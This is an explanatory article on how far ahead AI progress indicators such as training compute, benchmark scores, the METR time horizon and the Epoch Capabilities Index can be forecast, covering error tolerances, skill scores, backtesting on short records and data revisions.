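# How Far Ahead AI Progress Indicators Can Be Predicted

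## AI progress indicators and how they are forecast

An AI progress indicator is a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly and treat as a sign of how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. Examples include the amount of computation used to train the largest models and the best score so far on a standard test. Many of these indicators have grown at a fairly steady rate for years, so the usual way to forecast them is to extend the past trend to a later date.

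A forecast's usefulness depends on its lead time, which is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. A trend that gives a good estimate for next quarter may give a useless one for 2030. Decisions that rely on AI forecasts tend to take years to make or carry out. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the power plants that supply it can take longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. AI safety research also takes years to produce useful results. The best-tested forecasts of AI indicators reach only months ahead, so planners often rely on extrapolations several times longer than any forecast with a track record.

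### Four kinds of indicator

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There may be larger runs, since developers do not always disclose their training compute and some figures are outside estimates.

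A second group of indicators tracks prices, both of hardware and of running a model at fixed quality. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The price of running a model at fixed quality is what a user pays to reach a given score on a given test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten a year. The same paper finds that the price of running frontier models, where quality is not held fixed, has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In an earlier analysis of six tests, Epoch AI found that the fixed-quality price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

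Benchmark scores are the most familiar indicators of AI progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually a percentage. As models improve, the score follows an S-shaped curve, and only the middle of the curve carries much information. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark cannot distinguish a bad model from a terrible one, since both score about 0%, or a good model from a superb one, since both score about 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves almost no further improvement to forecast. Some benchmarks are still in the middle of the curve, such as OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, on which OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

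Researchers have designed a fourth kind of measure to avoid this saturation. One prominent example is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's benchmark scores into one number, much as an Elo rating sums up a chess player's results. Epoch AI currently fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6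 Astra scored 166.

These indicators measure progress only indirectly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would therefore not establish when a model could do those jobs.

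### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows fivefold a year looks almost flat at first and then rises almost vertically. Researchers therefore plot most of these series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. In Poleg's chart of training compute on the site *Old/New*, for example, each step up the axis is a tenfold increase. On this scale, exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, appears as a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate.

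*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the METR time horizon, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date. Such a line is simple to extend, which makes forecasting look easy, but the logarithmic scale also makes errors look small. On a chart where each step is a factor of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by less than a third of a step.

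The steepness of the line is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, then the quantity multiplies each year by

2^(12/*d*).

A doubling every 7 months gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A doubling every 3.6 months gives 2^3.33, or about tenfold growth a year. The gap between the two compounds over time, as the last column below shows. That column assumes a constant growth rate and is not a forecast.

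| Series | Estimate from | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 1.5× | 3.3× |
| METR time horizon, 2019 to 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
| Training compute, since 2020 | Epoch AI | 5.2 months | 5× | 125× |
| METR time horizon, latest rate | Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 10× | 1,000× |

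Forecasting three years ahead requires a much larger extrapolation for the METR time horizon than for chip performance per dollar. At its latest rate, the time horizon would double ten times in that period, while chip performance per dollar would double less than twice.

The ECI needs no logarithm because its points already behave somewhat like a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the METR time horizon when the index launched. By that conversion, the current frontier trend of 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings a year.

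### Records that rise in jumps

Most of these series record only the best system so far, so the value on any date is the highest figure reached by then. Statisticians call this a running maximum. It never falls, and it stays flat until the day a company releases a stronger model, when it jumps.

Epoch AI's list of ECI record-holders shows the individual steps behind one trend. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, the record rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Thirteen models held the record over those 21 months. The largest jump was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, and the smallest was 0.3, from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. New records came between 16 and 104 days apart. The trend of 14 points a year is an average over these jumps, and hardly any of them is close to that rate.

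At a lead time of a few weeks, the most likely outcome is often that the record does not change. Whether it does depends on release schedules as much as on technical progress. Thirteen records in 21 months is also a small sample, and the records are hardly independent, because ten of the thirteen models came from one company.

Measurement error is a further difficulty. The 90% interval for o3-pro, which held the record in the summer of 2025, runs from 146.0 to 151.3, which includes the score of 150 for its successor, GPT-5. Because the record is a running maximum, a model whose score is too high by chance is also more likely to enter it. New results can shift the scores of old models too, because Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once. Lee's article gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, for instance, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter,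 *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. The two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the current trend.

METR also does not measure every notable model, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* it warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable systems. A model can be in public use for some time before METR publishes its time horizon.

### Points, intervals and distributions

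The simplest forecast is a point forecast, which gives a single value or date. A forecaster can fix the date and predict the value ("training compute will be X FLOP at the end of 2028") or fix the value and predict the date. Most AI forecasts in headlines predict a date.

An interval forecast gives a range, ideally with a stated probability that the truth will fall inside it. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to estimate that AI would reach a METR time horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031, a lead time of roughly three to six years. A distributional forecast gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes, for example a 10% chance before 2027 and a 50% chance before 2029. It is the most useful form for anyone who has to prepare for unlikely but damaging outcomes, which a point forecast does not show.

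Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* gives the common rule of thumb that a 95% interval is about the forecast plus or minus two standard deviations of the forecast error. Such intervals normally widen with lead time. How quickly they widen depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, which may be false, so the model with the narrowest interval is not necessarily the best.

An interval for a past growth rate is also easily mistaken for a forecast interval, which would have to allow for changes in the rate as well. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth of training compute, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold over three years. That range is already wide, but it reflects only uncertainty about the past rate.

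The word "horizon" has two unrelated meanings in this field. The METR time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. A METR time horizon of two hours means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works alone for two hours. A forecast horizon measures how far ahead a prediction reaches. Many forecasting texts, including the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, use the term for any distance ahead. In stricter usage, that distance is the lead time, and the forecast horizon is the longest lead time at which a method still meets a stated standard of accuracy. The forecast horizon of the METR time horizon would therefore be in months or years of calendar time, regardless of how many hours of work the models can handle.

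### Growth, fit and predictability

Much of the confusion about AI forecasts comes from failing to distinguish how fast an indicator grows, how well a curve fits its past values, and how far ahead anyone can predict it.

A growth rate depends on the period it is averaged over and on which models are counted. Training compute has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, but Epoch AI puts the figure at 4.4-fold a year for AI models since 2010. Regular growth makes a series easier to predict, whether the growth is fast or slow. Chip performance per dollar is the slowest-growing series in the table above, but its growth has been irregular. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who had extended the flat stretch by a year or two would have missed the doubling.

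Fit measures only how closely a curve matches the past data used to draw it. The statistician Rob Hyndman, quoted in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016), warns that "a model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." One reason is that very different curves can fit the same data. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, and METR notes that when such a curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of its ceiling. The curves would all fit well, but their long-range forecasts would differ greatly.

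The METR time horizon is the clearest warning that a trend can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. An exponential line fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried, and Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models in their data, lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and they said that the trend might have sped up. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is far below the interval. METR has changed its set of tasks since then, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a forecaster who kept the old slope would have underestimated the time horizon by another factor of three for every year that the faster rate lasted.

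## What a forecast horizon is and how loss of skill measures it

To find a method's forecast horizon, a researcher compares its forecasts at successive lead times with what happened. The errors usually grow with lead time, and someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

Ecologists have developed the idea of a forecast horizon in the most detail. Like people who forecast AI, they lack the well-understood equations that weather forecasters have, and they often have short records. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the horizon as the distance at which a forecast's "proficiency" falls below a threshold. Proficiency can be any measure of how good the forecast is, and the threshold separates useful forecasts from useless ones.

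### Error, lead time and tolerance

The procedure is simple. The forecaster picks an error measure, such as the average absolute error, works it out separately for each lead time, and plots the results. If *E*(*L*) is the average error at lead time *L*, and *T* is the largest error that the user can accept, then the forecast horizon *h* is the longest lead time for which

*E*(*L*) ≤ *T* at every *L* up to *h*.

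The definition includes the words "at every *L* up to *h*" because errors do not always grow steadily. In seasonal forecasting, a method sometimes fails at one lead time and does well again at a longer one. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the return of skill". Under this definition, the horizon ends at the first failure. The errors also have to come from forecasts that used no data from after the forecast date, which usually requires a backtest.

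A horizon found this way depends on the method, the series and the tolerance, so it makes little sense to ask how far ahead "AI progress" is predictable without specifying all three. *The ecological forecast horizon revisited* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Wesselkamp and colleagues, reports tests of aiLand, a machine-learning model that forecasts soil temperature, at 13 stations in France. With a tolerance of 1.5 °C, its median horizon was 6 hours at the surface and 14 days, the longest lead time tested, at a depth of 5 to 20 cm. The researchers also measured how long the same forecasts did better than those of ecLand, a physical model of the same soil. By that standard, the horizon was 12 hours at the surface and less than two days at 5 to 20 cm.

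Small changes in tolerance can matter as much. Wesselkamp and colleagues also tested a model that predicts the height of trees in the city forest of Freiburg. They first set the tolerance at one yield class, a grade foresters use for how productive a stand of trees is. The average horizon for Douglas fir was then zero years, because the forecast was already outside the tolerance when the simulation began. When the tolerance was two yield classes, the forecasts for three of the five species stayed within it for the full 65 years of the simulation.

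Petchey and colleagues think an arbitrary tolerance is good enough for basic research, and they used correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 in two of their own examples. For applied work, they want the people who will use the forecast to set the tolerance before anyone runs a model. Otherwise, a forecaster who has already seen the errors could choose a tolerance that makes the method look good.

For AI indicators, the tolerance will usually be a factor rather than a fixed amount, because the series grow exponentially. An error of a factor of four is two doublings. Training compute doubles about every 5.2 months, so a forecast with that error is about ten months early or late. Chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, so the same error puts the forecast off by more than three years. A planner who cares about dates should therefore set the tolerance in months.

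### Absolute, relative and potential limits

Wesselkamp and colleagues distinguish three kinds of horizon, which they call forecast limits. (They use "forecast horizon" for the whole period that a forecast covers.)

The absolute limit, defined above, is where *E*(*L*) reaches a fixed tolerance *T*. It is the right limit for someone who knows how large an error they can accept, as a power company deciding on the size of a substation may. Many users of AI forecasts do not know this, and Wesselkamp and colleagues say that ready-made tolerances are rare in ecology too.

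The relative limit replaces the fixed tolerance with a rival forecast. If *B*(*L*) is the average error of a baseline forecast at lead time *L*, the skill of the method is

skill(*L*) = 1 − *E*(*L*) / *B*(*L*).

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the method did no better than the baseline, and a negative number means it did worse. A skill of 0.3 means the method removed 30% of the baseline's error. The relative limit is the lead time at which skill falls to zero, after which the method is no longer worth using over a simpler rule. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts are scored on the same outcomes. At one French station, aiLand's forecasts of soil moisture beat the station's long-term average for about three days at the surface and about 20 days at 5 to 20 cm.

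The potential limit needs no observations at all. The forecaster runs the model many times from almost identical starting points and watches the runs drift apart. If *V*(*L*) is the variance of the runs at lead time *L*, and *V* is the variance of the model's long-run fluctuations, one measure of potential predictability is

1 − *V*(*L*) / *V*.

It starts near 1 and falls to zero when the runs are as scattered as random draws from the long-run distribution, because the starting values no longer help. The potential limit is how far ahead the model could forecast if the world worked exactly as the model does.

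Any of these limits is an average over forecasts that started on different dates, and the limit can vary widely from one start to another. Wesselkamp and colleagues simulated a single animal population and forecast it from many starting points. From one starting point, the forecast stopped beating the long-run average after 9 generations. When they averaged skill over all the starting points, the forecasts beat the long-run average for 22 generations. When they instead found the horizon for each starting point and averaged those, they got 16 generations, with a standard deviation of 12. A horizon reported without its range or averaging method could be any of these three figures.

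A single number also doesn't show how skill is lost. Petchey and colleagues point out that a forecast that is excellent for a year and then collapses can have the same horizon as one that starts out mediocre and slowly gets worse. Someone who needs a forecast six months ahead would much prefer the excellent one. Publishing the whole curve of error against lead time is therefore better, because readers can use it to find the horizon for their own error tolerance.

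### Scoring distributional forecasts

The same method works for probability forecasts, but it needs a different error measure. Comparing only the middle of the forecast distribution with the outcome would ignore whether the forecaster's uncertainty was reasonable. The usual solution is a proper score, on which forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Wesselkamp and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that the outcome is *x* or less, and let *H*(*x*) be 0 for values below the actual outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Then

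CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)]² d*x*.

A lower score is better. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared on the same scale.

Suppose three forecasters predict an indicator on a logarithmic scale, each giving a bell curve whose centre turns out to be one doubling too low. The forecaster who gave a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings scores 0.89, the one who gave 1 doubling scores 0.60, and the one who gave 5 doublings scores 1.25, where lower is better. A point forecast with the same error would have scored 1. The overconfident forecaster does worse than the one whose stated uncertainty matched the size of the miss, but the very vague forecaster does worst of all. Skill is again 1 minus the ratio of the method's score to the baseline's, except that the baseline must now be a distribution too.

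### The economists' version

Economists have mostly studied series that fluctuate around a fixed mean, such as the quarterly growth rate of GDP. The natural baseline for these series is to forecast the mean every time, which gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the series. A better method has a smaller error at short lead times, but its error rises towards the variance as the lead time grows and the present becomes less informative. The horizon is the lead time at which the method's error reaches the variance.

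The simplest case is a series in which a fraction *a* of this quarter's distance from the mean carries over to the next quarter, plus a random shock. The best forecast *h* quarters ahead is then the mean plus *a*^*h* times today's distance from it, and the share of the variance that this forecast removes is

*R*²(*h*) = *a*^(2*h*).

*How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) estimates *a* at 0.42 for US GDP growth between 1996 and 2016. By the formula, a forecast removes about 18% of the variance one quarter ahead, 3% two quarters ahead, and 0.5% three quarters ahead.

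This never quite reaches zero, so a forecaster who knew *a* exactly would never reach a horizon. Real forecasters have to estimate *a*, which adds error. Breitung and Knüppel simulated this with the same value of *a*, starting from 100 quarters of data. One quarter ahead, the squared error was 88% of the variance. Two quarters ahead it was 103%, so the forecaster would have done better to predict the mean. *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* includes this effect in its definition of the "content horizon", the lead time beyond which a forecasting model predicts no better than the mean. That horizon depends on how long past values of the series keep affecting later ones and on how well the forecaster can estimate the model.

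With a limited record, a forecast can also beat the mean by luck. Breitung and Knüppel therefore start by assuming that the forecast is useless, meaning its expected squared error is at least as large as the variance of the outcome. They test this assumption one quarter ahead, then two quarters ahead, and so on until they can no longer reject it. The horizon is the last lead time at which they can. In their plain-language summary, *The trouble with predictions* (2018), they apply two such tests to the average forecasts of professional economists for the G7 countries and the euro area. One checks whether forecasts and outcomes are correlated, and they found it more reliable in small samples. It gave a median horizon of two quarters for GDP growth and three for consumer price inflation. For GDP growth, the horizons for individual countries ranged from one quarter to five.

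These tests can easily miss a horizon that exists. In one set of simulations with 50 forecasts and a true horizon of one quarter, an older standard test found no usable forecast at any lead time in 88% of runs. The correlation test found the right horizon in 59%. Few AI series have close to 50 independent forecasts at one lead time, so when a test finds no skill in forecasts of these series, that is weak evidence that the forecasts have none.

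The result also depends on how the series is defined. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) found that forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of growth over a whole year were informative for about four quarters. The horizons differ mostly because growth over a year is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and a forecaster looking one quarter ahead already knows three of them. Similarly, an AI indicator's growth over the year ending next quarter will look predictable because most of that year has already happened. Galbraith and Tkacz also found that many published economic forecasts extended well past the content horizon for their series.

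### Why this fails for series that keep growing

Most AI indicators have no mean to return to. The variance of a growing series depends mainly on the length of the record, so it is useless as a baseline for judging forecast errors. An indicator that doubles every six months covers ten doublings in a five-year record, with a variance of about 8.3 squared doublings. A method that is typically wrong by one doubling appears to remove 88% of that variance. Over a ten-year record, the same method with the same errors appears to remove 97%. As Breitung and Knüppel note, for such series the measure tends to its maximum whether or not the forecasts contain any information.

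Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, offer a way around the missing mean. They compare the expected loss from a forecast *j* periods ahead with the expected loss from a forecast *k* periods ahead, where *k* is much larger:

*P* = 1 − (loss at *j*) / (loss at *k*).

With *k* set at ten years, they found that the predictability of US private investment was close to 80% one quarter ahead, about 20% one year ahead, and practically zero beyond two years. Their measure also works for some series without a fixed mean, including a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. With squared errors, though, the predictability of a random walk is 1 − *j*/*k*, so the series is 90% predictable one year ahead if *k* is ten years, but 50% if *k* is two. The data do not determine which *k* is correct. The measure is useful for ranking series with the same *j* and *k*, but it does not give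 a horizon.

Breitung and Knüppel's remedy is to test the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. For an AI indicator on a logarithmic scale, the change per quarter is its growth rate, which might well have a stable mean. But the baseline forecast is then average growth, which amounts to extending a straight line through the past data. Extending the trend therefore has zero skill at every lead time by construction, even if it lands within 20% of the truth three years out. The test shows whether anyone can predict when growth will be faster or slower than usual, which is a good question but rarely the one planners are asking. It also assumes that average growth stays the same, which is doubtful for at least one important series, since the doubling time of the METR time horizon went from about 7 months to 3.6.

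This leaves a fixed tolerance or a rival forecast as the practical choices for AI series, and the rival forecast has to be hard to beat. The traditional baseline for series without a fixed mean is "no change", but almost any forecast of growth will beat it for an indicator that grows severalfold a year. An extension of the long-run trend is much harder to beat. However, "no change" may be the best forecast available for nearly saturated benchmarks and, at lead times of a few weeks, for record scores. Petchey and colleagues mention a comparison of models for wild animal populations in which the most accurate model for some populations repeated the latest count. Wesselkamp and colleagues recommend using several baselines, and for AI series it would be sensible to report at least "no change" and the long-run trend.

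### One series, four horizons

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an indicator has doubled every six months on average, and a forecaster extends the past year's growth rate. One rival forecast is that the indicator will not change, and another extends the average growth rate of the whole record. The table gives the average absolute error of each forecast, in doublings, and the skill of the forecaster's method.

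| Lead time | Error: past year's trend | Error: no change | Error: long-run trend | Skill over no change | Skill over long-run trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 18 months | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 24 months | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 30 months | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 36 months | 2.9 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.52 | −0.38 |

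The past year's growth rate is a good guide at first because it reflects recent changes of pace. But it is a noisy estimate, and the error compounds as the forecast extends further ahead.

For a user who can accept an average error of a factor of 1.5 (0.58 doublings), the horizon is 6 months. For one who can accept a factor of 4 (2 doublings), it is 24 months. Measured against the long-run trend, the method has skill up to 18 months ahead. Its error after three years is still only half that of a "no change" forecast, so the horizon by that comparison lies beyond the end of the table.

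All four answers are correct, and they lead to different decisions. At 24 months the forecast is still within a factor of four on average, which may be good enough for a rough plan. But the long-run trend is slightly more accurate by then, so there is no reason to use the more elaborate method. The skill of 0.52 at 36 months means very little, because the typical forecast at that lead time is wrong by a factor of about seven.

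Individual forecasts can miss by more than the tolerance even when the average error is within it. If the average miss at 24 months is 1.6 doublings, some forecasts will probably miss by more than 2. A user for whom one bad miss would do serious harm should set a stricter standard, for example that nine in ten forecasts fall within a factor of four, which will give a shorter horizon.

### What a perfect model could predict

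All of these horizons measure how far ahead existing methods can predict. Petchey and colleagues distinguish this "realised predictability" from a system's intrinsic predictability, which is what the best possible model could achieve. A short realised horizon may mean that the future is very uncertain, or only that the method is poor. According to *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* (2019), the realised predictability of one model gives no information about whether the system is inherently predictable.

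A good model does not guarantee predictability either. In an example from Bozzuto and Ives (2024), "heads and tails are equally likely" is an excellent model of a coin flip, but it hardly helps predict the next one. In chaotic systems, very small errors in the starting values can ruin a forecast even when the model is exact and there is no randomness. Petchey and colleagues simulated a chaotic animal population and gave the forecaster slightly wrong values for its growth rate and starting size. The correlation between forecast and truth fell from almost 1 to near zero within 30 generations. When they added random births and deaths, the correlation fell much sooner.

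Wesselkamp and colleagues warn that all their limits are conditional on the forecasting model, so the potential limit is not an estimate of intrinsic predictability. It is an upper bound for that model, assuming the model is true. If the model leaves out something that makes the real system more erratic, the limit will be too long. In the extreme case, a model with no randomness and no uncertainty about its parameters or starting values has an infinite horizon. A bare exponential curve through past AI data is such a model. Every run gives the same line, so its potential limit is infinite regardless of how predictable AI progress is.

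Realised horizons can also get longer. Weather forecasts reach further ahead than they did a few decades ago because forecasters have more computing power and better ways of feeding observations into their models. Forecasts of AI indicators might improve too, for example if developers disclosed more about their planned training runs. So a measured horizon of 18 months would be good evidence of how far ahead to trust the method today, but not that forecasting further ahead will always be impossible.

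## Backtesting a forecast on short and revised records

Plotting error against lead time requires many old forecasts, and for most AI indicators nobody made them. A backtest creates the forecasts that someone could have made at past dates, using only the data available at the time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports a large backtest on the costs of 53 technologies, and most of its design carries over to AI series.

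### The procedure

1. Pick a past date, which statisticians call the forecast origin.
2. Hide all data from after that date.
3. Fit the forecasting method to what remains.
4. Forecast every later date for which the record has a value.
5. Write down each error with its lead time.
6. Move the origin forward one step and repeat until the data run out.

Averaging the errors at each lead time then gives the error curve *E*(*L*). Moving the origin matters because a forecast from a single starting date may be accurate by luck. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) notes that several origins test the method under a wider range of conditions.

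Farmer and Lafond fitted each forecast to the five latest yearly changes in cost, which takes six years of data. A series of *T* yearly values then yields

(*T* − 6)(*T* − 5) / 2

forecasts. Twenty years of data give 105 of them, which sounds like plenty. But 14 of the 105 look one year ahead, and only one looks 14 years ahead.

### Expanding and rolling windows

At each new origin, the researcher has to decide how much of the past to use. An expanding window keeps everything since the record began. A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest value whenever it takes in a new one. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer the expanding window for short series because it uses all the data.

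Using more past data is the right choice if the growth rate is stable, because it averages out more noise. If the rate has changed, the older data bias the estimate towards the old rate. Farmer and Lafond chose a window of five yearly changes to get as many test forecasts as possible, not because it forecast best. When they lengthened the window to as many as 16, the errors fell roughly as they would for a process with constant parameters.

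In the January 2026 figures from METR (2026), the time horizon's doubling time was 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extended for two years, those rates give growth of about 13-fold, 48-fold and 300-fold. The choice of starting year can therefore change the two-year forecast by a factor of 23.

Rossi and Inoue (2012) warn that repeating the standard tests across window sizes can amount to data snooping, and they propose tests that consider a wide range of sizes together. A simpler precaution is to publish the results for every window, not just the one that worked.

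### How little a short record holds

Six years of data contain at most three non-overlapping two-year periods, and the forecaster needs some of those years to fit the first trend. Suppose an indicator has 24 quarterly changes and the forecaster uses the first 12 for that fit. The table shows what is left for testing.

| Lead time | Forecasts | Separate periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 12 | 12 |
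| 2 quarters | 11 | 6 |
| 1 year | 9 | 3 |
| 2 years | 5 | 1 |
| 3 years | 1 | 1 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 |

The five two-year forecasts start one quarter apart, so each shares seven of its eight quarters with the next. If a new model causes a jump in one of the shared quarters, it throws off several forecasts. For a random walk with a known average step, the five forecast errors provide only as much information about whether the method runs too high or too low as 1.25 independent errors would. In practice, the forecasts also share most of the data used to estimate their trends, which reduces that information further.

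Any comparison of two methods has to allow for this overlap. Economists commonly use the Diebold–Mariano test, which Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe as essentially a robust *t*-statistic. For each forecast, the researcher subtracts one method's loss, such as its squared error, from the other's. If *d* is the average of *n* such differences, the statistic is

*d* / √(*V*/*n*).

For forecasts *L* steps ahead, the usual choice of *V* is

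*V* = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_(*L*−1)),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γ_*k* is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart. A researcher who leaves out the covariances treats overlapping forecasts as separate trials, and a single lucky stretch can then look like a significant result.

With little data, the correction can break down. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the estimate of *V* is frequently negative for forecasts several steps ahead, so it has no real square root. The paper examines several remedies, including estimators that are always positive, but none of them adds data. At a lead time of eight quarters, the formula needs seven covariances, and the five forecasts in the table are enough to estimate only four.

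Holding data back also leaves less data for comparing models. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* argues that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, and that models can be compared with simpler and more compelling methods that use the full sample. So a backtest is a poor way to decide whether an indicator's growth is exponential, and is properly used to measure how quickly a given method's errors grow with lead time.

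### Surrogate data

Overlapping forecast errors are hard to judge by formula, so Farmer and Lafond used simulation. They assumed that a particular process had produced the record, then used that process to generate artificial versions of it, which they called "surrogate data".

A researcher may believe that an indicator is a random walk with drift, meaning that its logarithm moves by a steady average step plus a random shock that is never undone. The researcher estimates the average step and the typical size of the shocks, then uses them to simulate a series as long as the real one. The researcher then runs the same backtest on the simulated series, with the same windows, origins and lead times, and records the average error. Repeating the simulation and backtest thousands of times gives the range of average errors to expect if the assumption is true. Because the simulated forecasts overlap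 just as the real ones do, this range already accounts for the overlap.

If the real error falls outside the range, the assumed process is probably wrong. Farmer and Lafond rejected a version with independent shocks because its simulated squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. The real errors fell within the range for a version in which each shock partly carries over into the next year. This result is somewhat weaker because they chose the strength of the carry-over to match the observed errors, although that one number had to fit 20 lead times.

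Passing the backtest does not establish that the assumed process is right. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) applied the method to 51 products and technologies. They say they showed only that the errors were compatible with their model, and did not check whether a spurious relationship could have produced the same errors. On a short AI series, the simulated range will be so wide that almost any assumption will pass. It makes sense to run the backtest first on simulated series whose growth rate changes halfway through. If the test seldom detects the change, a pass on the real data is little evidence that the assumed process is right.

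### Data revised since the forecast date

A forecaster in 2024 had only the figures available in 2024. Someone backtesting today normally downloads the current figures, which may include corrections that depend on later results. Economists use the term "data vintage" for the figures as they stood on a given date.

METR's January 2026 revision shows how much revised data can change a backtest. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and that for GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214. An exponential curve through those two models has a doubling time of 159 days in the old figures and 109 days in the new ones. A forecaster at the time of GPT-5's release could have found only the 159-day figure. A careless backtest would use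 the 109-day figure, which is almost exactly the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues now report, and would make the forecast look much more accurate than it would have been.

The 19 models that METR did not re-estimate include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a series going back to 2019 has to mix old and new measurements. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and changed the values for earlier models less.

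Errors that inflate every value by the same factor do less harm, because the growth rate is still correct. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move individual METR time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The January revision changed the trend more because it lowered the time horizons of old models and raised those of new ones.

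New results can shift old models' ECI scores, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method as well. An ECI score downloaded today for a 2024 model therefore contains information from 2026. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) calls this data leakage and warns that it can also occur when researchers smooth or normalise a whole series before splitting it.

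Compute estimates change when developers disclose more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with at most 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Outside estimates above that level will have to come down, and a later backtest will contain figures that no forecaster had in mid-2026.

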